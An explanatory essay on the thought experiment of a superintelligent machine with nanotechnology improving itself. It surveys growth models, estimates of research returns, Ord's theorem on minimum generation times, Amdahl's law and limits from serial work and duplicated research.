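# How fast could a superintelligent machine with nanotechnology improve itself, and what would limit it?

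## What is the thought experiment, and what counts as a limit on speed?

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. A weak form of this already exists, since people use AI systems to help build the next ones. The thought experiment is about an extreme form, in which a machine with intelligence far beyond human ability runs an enormous number of thinking processes at once and can rebuild its own hardware atom by atom. Would anything limit how fast such a machine could improve?

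The rebuilding would depend on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build a wide range of objects by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. Nobody has this ability, and nobody knows whether it is possible. The word "nanotechnology" is misleading here because laboratories and companies already use it for things they make. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, gives carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes as examples. It does not count these as "atomically precise manufacturing" because they do not allow programmable manufacture of large objects.

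No superintelligent machine exists either, so the evidence has to come from physics, engineering estimates, mathematical models of growth and the behaviour of current AI systems.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) sketched the argument. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one at the level of "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

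The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

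The argument can't show that better machines would lead to an explosion without establishing how long each round of design takes and how much it improves the machine. Good's definition specifies neither. A machine that took ten years to design each successor, and gained one per cent each time, would still fit the definition. Its successors would eventually leave human intelligence behind, but too slowly for this to be an explosion.

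The hardware half of the thought experiment goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern, a few at a time, under programmed control. Since an assembler is itself a pattern of atoms, assemblers could build copies of themselves, which would make them replicators. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's picture of a factory shrunk below the size of a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for building replicas. A version made of a million atoms could have as many as ten thousand moving parts. They also quote Drexler's caveat, from the same 1986 book, that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

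Drexler expected assemblers to transform computing as well. A simple mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide would fit in a hundredth of a cubic micron, far smaller than a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but in such a computer they would travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in about a tenth of the time. Electronic versions would be faster still. In the foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel, which is very nearly the machine in the thought experiment. Drexler wrote in 1986 that these developments would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, but forty years later there are no assemblers.

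Later writers combined the two ideas, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 work is usually cited for the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superhuman AI that uses a biology laboratory to build microscopic, self-copying factories. It cites algae as proof that such factories can exist, since algae are a micron wide, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. Algae are good evidence for small, fast replicators but much weaker evidence for factories that build computers, because cells make their machinery from protein and, as Drexler pointed out, no cell makes diamond fibre.

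The philosopher Nick Bostrom filled part of the gap in Good's argument. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. On this view, a smarter machine speeds up improvement only if its effort grows faster than the difficulty.

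### More minds, faster minds and better minds

A machine could be superintelligent in several ways. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three types. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, whether or not it works faster.

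A made-up research project shows why the division matters. Suppose one ordinary researcher would need 1,000 days to finish it. The researcher would spend 800 of those days on work that any number of people could share, such as checking separate cases. Another 100 would go to serial reasoning, in which no step can begin until the one before it has finished. The last 100 would be spent waiting for an experiment, such as growing a crystal. Suppose also that a better researcher would halve the thinking and find an experiment that takes 10 days instead of 100.

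| Who does the project | Shared work (days) | Chain of reasoning (days) | Experiment (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary researcher | 800 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A million ordinary researchers | under 0.001 | 100 | 100 | about 200 |
| One researcher, 1,000 times faster | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | about 101 |
| One better researcher, at ordinary speed | 400 | 50 | 10 | 460 |
| A million better researchers, 1,000 times faster | almost 0 | 0.05 | 10 | about 10 |

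A million researchers make the project only five times quicker, because extra people can't shorten the chain of reasoning or the crystal experiment. Faster thinking shortens the reasoning, but only a better idea can shorten the experiment, and nobody can say in advance how much better a superintelligence's ideas would be. The table probably also understates how much the quality of thinking matters. If the project needs an insight that no ordinary researcher would ever have, it would never finish under the conditions in the first three rows.

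The imagined machine has all three advantages, but the thought experiment emphasizes sheer numbers. Good similarly thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", even though he granted computers perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate. The passage appears in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, distinguish three ways an AI can improve its successors. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, better training data and better ways of using a given computer. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

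Nanotechnology would act most directly on chip production, where assemblers would replace today's factories and could multiply themselves before starting on the chips. It would also speed up chip design, because designers could get a prototype soon after finishing a drawing and find its flaws sooner. They could also try three-dimensional, atomically exact circuits that present methods cannot make. The software loop would gain only indirectly, from more and faster computers. A machine without nanotechnology could still run the software loop, which is why much of the debate about speed concerns software alone.

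These loops currently take anywhere from seconds to decades, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, can take seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could drive an intelligence explosion alone, because each affects only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research.

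A self-improvement loop can also have little effect. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. Google's staff use the search engine in their work, so they get slightly faster at improving it. But if searching takes up half a per cent of their working hours, they save only a twentieth of a per cent of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. An AI's progress would accelerate substantially only if the AI did a large share of the work on its successor.

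As of August 2026, Ord described the automation of AI research as partial. AI systems help write the code for new AI systems, run experiments to improve them, and have found more efficient algorithms. Leading companies talk about giving AI more and more of the work of designing and building its successor.

### What "limit" can mean

A limit on such a machine could mean a ceiling on its capability, a cap on its growth rate, or a shortest possible generation time. Generation time is the time from starting work on a successor to having that successor at work. Ord distinguishes these three limits, which have quite different consequences.

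The ceiling gets the most attention, but it could lie at several heights. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate the room left for improvement in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

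Their software estimate starts from the brain. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, and they assumed that training a GPT-6 would take 10^29, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement if an operation is worth the same in both. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17, and they use the midpoint, 13. Chip technology adds about 6 and chip production about 5, which brings the total to roughly 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would raise it to about 33. They present this as a rough note, and the software range alone spans a factor of a hundred million, but even its low end leaves room for a billionfold improvement.

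Some critics expect a much lower limit on intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty grows so quickly in any forecast that extra computing power soon stops helping, which limits how intelligently anything can act. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people are near them. Sotala's evidence includes a forecasting tournament on world events, in which the best amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other entrants were 100 days ahead. This shows that it is possible to do better than the typical forecaster, but not how much better than the best one. Lawrence's argument concerns how capable a machine could become, which Sotala treats as a separate question from how quickly it could get there.

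The ceiling on improvement is separate from the speed of reaching it. Twenty-four orders of magnitude is about 80 doublings. If each generation of machines doubles effective compute, reaching that ceiling takes 80 years at one generation a year, but less than three months at one a day. A process with a low ceiling can also be fast. For example, a program that rewrites its own scaffold might double its output every minute and run out of improvements after three minutes, at eight times its starting level. The yearly process would take three years to match that gain, then continue improving for another 77.

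A cap on the growth rate, unlike a ceiling, limits how fast something can grow but not how large it can get. Suppose that a factory can make at most 1,000 processors a day. The stock of processors then rises in a straight line, however clever the designs, and the percentage growth falls as the stock gets larger. If the factory can also build more factories, but the whole complex cannot grow by more than 10 per cent a week, growth is exponential at that rate. Faster thinking would not speed up growth in either case.

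Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, because each kind of improvement seems to need some time, and it is much easier to imagine cutting that time by a large factor than cutting it to zero. If every generation takes at least a month and adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. But a minimum generation time does not by itself cap the growth rate. If monthly generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and then 16, capability rises 1,024-fold in four months, compared with 16-fold under steady doubling.

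Generation time and doubling time are different measures. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, so it depends on both the length of a cycle (the generation time) and the gain per cycle. A one-second cycle that doubles capability and a two-second cycle that quadruples it have the same doubling time. If gains per cycle keep growing, doubling time can shrink towards zero while generation time stays constant.

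A self-improving machine could reach more than one of these limits in turn. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI takes over the research and generation times fall, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times can fall no further, and flatten out only when capability nears its ceiling. The steady phase could still be very fast by human standards. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

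## Can each improvement keep making the next one faster?

Whether a smarter machine improves faster depends on the balance that Bostrom described, between its research effort and the difficulty of the next improvement. Researchers often put that balance into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the machine's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, and k scales that rate. The exponent r measures how strongly the rate depends on capability. If r is 1, a machine twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises. If r is above 1, the percentage rises with capability, and growth is super-exponential.

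In this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 23 years | 75 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 6 months | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
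| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 17 hours | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called singular growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability starts at A₀ and always rises at least as fast as kA^r, it reaches infinity within a time of A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1)). With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, that limit is 4 years for r = 1.5 and 20 years for r = 1.1.

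In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. The date when the equation gives infinite capability is useful because something outside the equation must take over before then.

### Where r comes from

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

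dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort among people working at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of technology halves each time A quadruples.

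With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1−β, so growth always slows. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too.

AI could change this, because better software supplies more researchers. Let A be the efficiency with which AI software uses computers, and C the amount of computing available. If AI does all the research, the workforce L is C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

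dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and it exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth becomes 15 per cent faster after each doubling. If the values are swapped, it becomes 13 per cent slower.

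### Is r above 1 for AI software?

Researchers cannot estimate λ and β separately from the available data, so they estimate the ratio λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. This ratio, usually called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They calculate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

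Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They chose a figure between the doubling time for training efficiency, about eight months, and the doubling time for the amount of text a dollar buys from a model of a given quality, about 3.6 months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the returns above 1.

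The newest estimate is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07. Tadepalli compared this with earlier estimates, including those by Davidson and Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess in 2024.

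| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

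Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill also warn that such estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and results.

Tadepalli argues that efficiency is only half of the condition. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a star AI researcher, which is hard to believe. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks slow the whole process. Tadepalli estimates this second kind of return at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli does not treat that as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute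 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion also requires that thinking can substitute for this computing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strongly AI progress already speeds up further progress. They multiplied three numbers. The returns to research were about 1. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, by about 6.5 points. Each extra point made research about 9 per cent more productive. The product is about 0.6. Progress would sustain its own acceleration only if the product were above 1, which would take a productivity gain of about 15 per cent per point. The 9 per cent is a rough figure based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

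This does not contradict Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues measured a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli's condition describes what happens in the long run as AI takes over more of that work.

Including the chip loops makes acceleration more likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives judgement-based estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, which reached a singularity within six years.

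### Why a fixed generation time rules out singular growth

All these growth equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain feeding back into research immediately. In reality, there is a delay before each gain speeds up research. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps in AI development are often far longer.

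Suppose a new generation of machine arrives every month and each one adds the square of its predecessor's capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fourth month. The continuous equation with the same numbers (r = 2, k = 1 a month) reaches infinity after half a month, before the first new generation arrives.

The monthly version never reaches infinity, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of generations can arrive before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum. Growth can still be super-exponential, as it is here. In continuous equations, super-exponential growth avoids reaching infinity in finite time only in special cases such as dA/dt = A log A, whereas with a minimum generation time it always does.

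Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for singular growth when generation times can change:

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, however many generations there are. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
2. Capability must eventually pass every finite level.

Growth is singular if and only if both conditions hold. Generation times of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to 2 years, so they meet the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it, because their total grows without limit. There would be about 12,000 generations in the first ten years and more than 270 million in the next ten, but the number before any given date would still be finite.

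The theorem is about infinity, so it can be a poor guide to practical speed. Ord compares two extreme cases, both starting at a capability of 1. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, so growth is not singular. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, but growth is singular. The first exceeds 10^600 in just over two years. The second is at about 70 after half a century and reaches infinity only after about 100 years, so the first is the greater concern for the next decade.

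### The four-year singularity, with a floor and a ceiling

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple example of singular growth in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and AIs take over the work of improving it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The following ones take six months, three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

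The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double each time. The cycles still shorten quickly enough for singular growth if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Both versions assume that only research takes time. But as Ord points out, each improvement in chips has needed more labour and money than the last, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture.

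The example is more realistic if no doubling can take less than a week and improvement stops after 110 doublings. That is about 33 orders of magnitude, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's rough estimate of the room for growth if AI could use all the sun's output. The first seven doublings take just under four years, as before. The eighth would take less than six days, so it and all later doublings take the one-week minimum instead. Those 103 weeks bring the total to about six years.

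| Shortest possible doubling | Accelerating phase | Steady phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 110 doublings in just under 4 years | none | just under 4 years |
| one day | 10 doublings in 4.0 years | 100 doublings in 0.3 years | 4.3 years |
| one week | 7 doublings in 4.0 years | 103 doublings in 2.0 years | 5.9 years |
| one month | 5 doublings in 3.9 years | 105 doublings in 8.8 years | 12.6 years |
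| one year | 1 doubling in 2 years | 109 doublings in 109 years | 111 years |

If no cycle can take less than a week, the accelerating phase makes computers only 128 times faster. Almost all of the improvement comes in the steady phase, so the length of the shortest cycle matters far more than the earlier acceleration. If computers became four times faster each week instead of twice as fast, the steady phase would take one year instead of two.

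The example goes through Ord's phases: a human-speed exponential, super-exponential growth, a machine-speed exponential and a plateau. In the simplest model of a plateau, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the machine has reached, so the ceiling would barely slow growth until near the end. The growth rate would be only 0.1% below its full value when the machine is ten doublings from the ceiling, and would fall to half its full value when the machine is one doubling away.

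### How delay limits the feedback

More research effort would not get round a long cycle. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections. Suppose that an AI developer makes a small improvement it did not expect. The number R is the size of the further improvement that this one leads to, compared with what it takes to offset the extra difficulty of later research:

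R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a unit of extra capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder each unit makes further progress. If a is 3, χ is 0.8 and σ is 1.2, then R is 2. A small advantage grows from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

The formula does not include the total amount of research. A developer with ten times the staff and computers progresses faster, but in the basic model the extra resources bring its feedback no closer to sustaining itself. Rapid progress alone is therefore poor evidence that R exceeds 1.

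When R is above 1, extra research makes an advantage grow faster, but only up to a limit. An improvement takes some time, τ, to lead to better research. Even with unlimited research throughput, an advantage can multiply by at most R in each period of length τ, so its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ.

If R = 2 and the delay is half a year, Burtsev's reference value, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.39 a year, so the advantage doubles every six months at best. Raising research throughput brings growth closer to this limit, but with diminishing returns. Solving Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of 16 months at a throughput where harder ideas alone would erode an advantage at a rate of 100 per cent a year. Ten times that throughput shortens the doubling time to about 7 months, and a hundred times shortens it to 6.1 months. Cutting the delay to one week would allow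 a doubling every week.

The machine's efficiency can still more than double in six months, because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the advantage squares the ratio between the machine's efficiency and what it would have been without the improvement. If the advantage doubled every six months, the fastest the limit allows, a lead of about 10 per cent would grow to 22, 49, 123 and then 395 per cent over two years. As in Ord's theorem, growth can be super-exponential despite a fixed delay.

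The feedback also runs out in Burtsev's model, because research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current approach. R eventually falls below 1, although a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and restart the process. In one scenario with no feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from what Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence to what Burtsev labels superintelligence. With the strongest feedback tested, it takes 0.45 years. This is less than a single half-year delay, which is possible because benefits from earlier improvements are still arriving. The scenarios are not forecasts, since no direct measurements of the feedback's strength exist and Burtsev chose values that show different kinds of behaviour.

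R can also exceed 1 for a group when it is below 1 for every member. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1. A machine made of many research processes could benefit in the same way if the processes could use each other's discoveries.

### What A measures, and what a measurement can show

In most estimates of r, A stands for efficiency, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. An explosion in efficiency would produce a vast number of AI researchers, but they might not be any more intelligent. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

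Even efficiency is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger computing scales. Those gains might not continue on a fixed stock of computers. One estimate in Tadepalli's collection counts only gains that do not depend on scale and finds a 2.6-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Using that figure alone would lower the estimated returns to research from 1.07 to about 0.1. Tadepalli found that better information about efficiency growth would reduce the uncertainty more than better information about all the other inputs combined.

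The choice of scale also affects how growth looks. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so strength itself has risen exponentially. Growth can therefore be super-exponential on one scale but not on another. The scale usually doesn't affect whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm.

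Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that makes one mistake every 100 hours on a set of tasks might improve to one every 1,000 hours, and then to none. The average time between its mistakes would then be infinite, but it would only have become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord has the same concern about time horizons, a popular measure based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

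Better measurements could not settle whether growth will be singular. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent from records of computing, power and benchmark scores. This can show whether improvement has been accelerating, but singular growth depends on how the pace of improvement responds to capability at every level still to come. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 300-fold in a year but would never become infinite.

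Acceleration can also stop if AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of AI development than others, which would cause "growth spurts". If two necessary processes each use half of the computing and AI improves only one of them, the total computing needed can never fall by more than half. The researchers' estimate that the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs describes 2026, but the loop appears to be getting stronger, so the estimate doesn't rule out sustained acceleration later.

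### Fast progress without singular growth

If efficiency now doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, it would double every 18 days with research at ten times the present pace. Efficiency would then double 20 times a year, which is a millionfold improvement. At that steady pace, 110 doublings would take five and a half years, slightly less than Solomonoff's accelerating machine would take with its one-week floor.

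The steady pace is a strong assumption, since it requires AI to keep offsetting the growing difficulty of research. But even a speed-up that fades could matter. If AI made research ten times faster overnight and r were only 0.5, progress would then slow, but efficiency would still improve 100-fold before growth fell back to its old rate. This would take about 16 months, compared with 40 months at the old rate.

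Some researchers consider a speed-up of this size possible. Assuming a fixed stock of computers, Davidson and Houlden concluded that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than it is now, and potentially more than 10 times faster. They thought a 30-fold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works. Ord argues that a ten-fold speed-up would be dangerous even if the curve of AI progress kept its present shape, because safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up with it.

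## Does more thinking at once mean faster progress?

In most models of a software explosion, the speed comes mainly from a growing number of AI researchers. The machine in the thought experiment would have far more minds than any of these models assume, but extra minds help only with work that many minds can do at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument about processors in 1967. If a fraction f of a job goes S times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

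speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If 1 per cent of the job is serial, f is 0.99, and no number of processors can finish the job more than 100 times as fast as one processor.

| Serial share of the job | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | A million workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 times as fast | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
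| 1% | 50 | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

Most of the speedup comes from the first workers added. If 1 per cent of a job is serial, a thousand workers finish it 91 times faster than one worker would, and a million finish it about 100 times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the formula to science, where AI speeds up some kinds of work much more than others. If AI made 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the whole would go only about 65 per cent faster.

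Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If serial work still takes 1 per cent of the time, a thousand processors can get through about 990 times as much work in the same period. A machine with a thousand minds might therefore study hundreds of chip designs in the time one mind needs to study one. This would improve its next generation only if the best of those designs were much better than a typical one.

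The law is also too strict where extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli derives a looser limit for a laboratory with L human researchers and unlimited computing. If AI does a fraction α of the research tasks, the laboratory's research capacity cannot exceed:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, from 0 (not at all) up towards 1. With 99 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0, the limit is 100 times L, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, it is 10,000 times L. The machine in the thought experiment would do every research task itself, so it would have no human bottleneck, but some of its work would still have to be done in sequence.

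### Problems with no parallel shortcut

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to show the difference between parallel and serial work. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on each other, so extra solvers would mostly have to wait, even though the total amount of work may be the same.

Their definition comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They call a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so a parallel method might take 20 steps, or 20² = 400. An inherently serial problem has no such method and might need something like a million steps, however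 many processors work on it.

The P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems that parallel computing cannot greatly speed up. A single computer can solve each of them in a reasonable time, and any other problem it can solve in a reasonable time can be translated into any one of them. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for all the problems a single computer can solve in a reasonable time, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which involves working out the final output of a network of logic gates. The obvious method goes through the gates in order, because each gate needs the results of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues assume, without proof, that no parallel method is dramatically faster.

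They expect many practical problems to be serial too, including mathematical reasoning and simulating colliding particles. Colliding billiard balls could in principle carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting their motion would also be a shortcut for every computation.

Extra processors can guess all the intermediate results in a chain of steps and check every step at once, instead of waiting for each one to finish, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has two possible outcomes, a chain of 40 steps needs about a trillion guesses, and a chain of 80 steps needs about a trillion trillion.

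Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem. Cases that come up in practice may be easier, and a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer. Still, the experiments they collect suggest that current AI benefits from doing steps in sequence. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same total amount of text. On PhD-level science questions, voting eventually stopped helping, but longer reasoning kept improving the answers. In a simulated movement task, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units.

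### Duplicated research

Research, unlike a calculation, also suffers from people repeating each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm add no more to knowledge than one team would.

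In the research equation, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the rate of discovery by N^λ, at a given level of technology. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of how strongly new ideas respond to research effort, which run from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many such studies, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, starts from a λ of 0.4 for software research, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 for research in general.

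| λ | Where the value comes from | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Speed-up from a million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | lowest estimate in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | *GATE* | 16 | 250 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 180 | 32,000 |
| 1 | no duplication | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For a million-fold increase in research effort, the choice of λ changes the estimated speed-up by a factor of thousands. We cannot determine the right value from historical data, because nobody has observed a field whose number of researchers grew that much. Research effort in the economy grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which is less than 40-fold in total.

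Trammell's main objection is that N^λ has no upper limit. If λ is above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

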